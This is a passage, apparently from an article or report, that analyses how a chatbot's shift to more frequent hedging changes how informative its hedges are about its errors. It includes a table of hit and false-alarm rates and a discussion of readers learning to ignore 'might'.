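|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 25% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 46% |
| Hedged claims | 115 | 469 |
| Error rate among hedged claims | 21.7% | 11.7% |
| Error rate among unhedged claims | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The model now hedges more than half of its errors, but the remaining unhedged claims are no less likely to be wrong than before. Hedged claims are only slightly more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, so readers have less reason to check them first. The extra hedges also make a later shift in the error rate harder to notice. If the error rate tripled to 30 percent, hedges would rise by 18 per 1,000 claims, compared with 30 under the old style.

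Readers may eventually adjust to the new style as well. In the gumball experiment, people took the cautious speaker's "might" to mean a higher chance than the confident speaker's. If readers learn that a chatbot says "might" about almost everything, they will probably start to ignore the word, even when it appears in a false claim.
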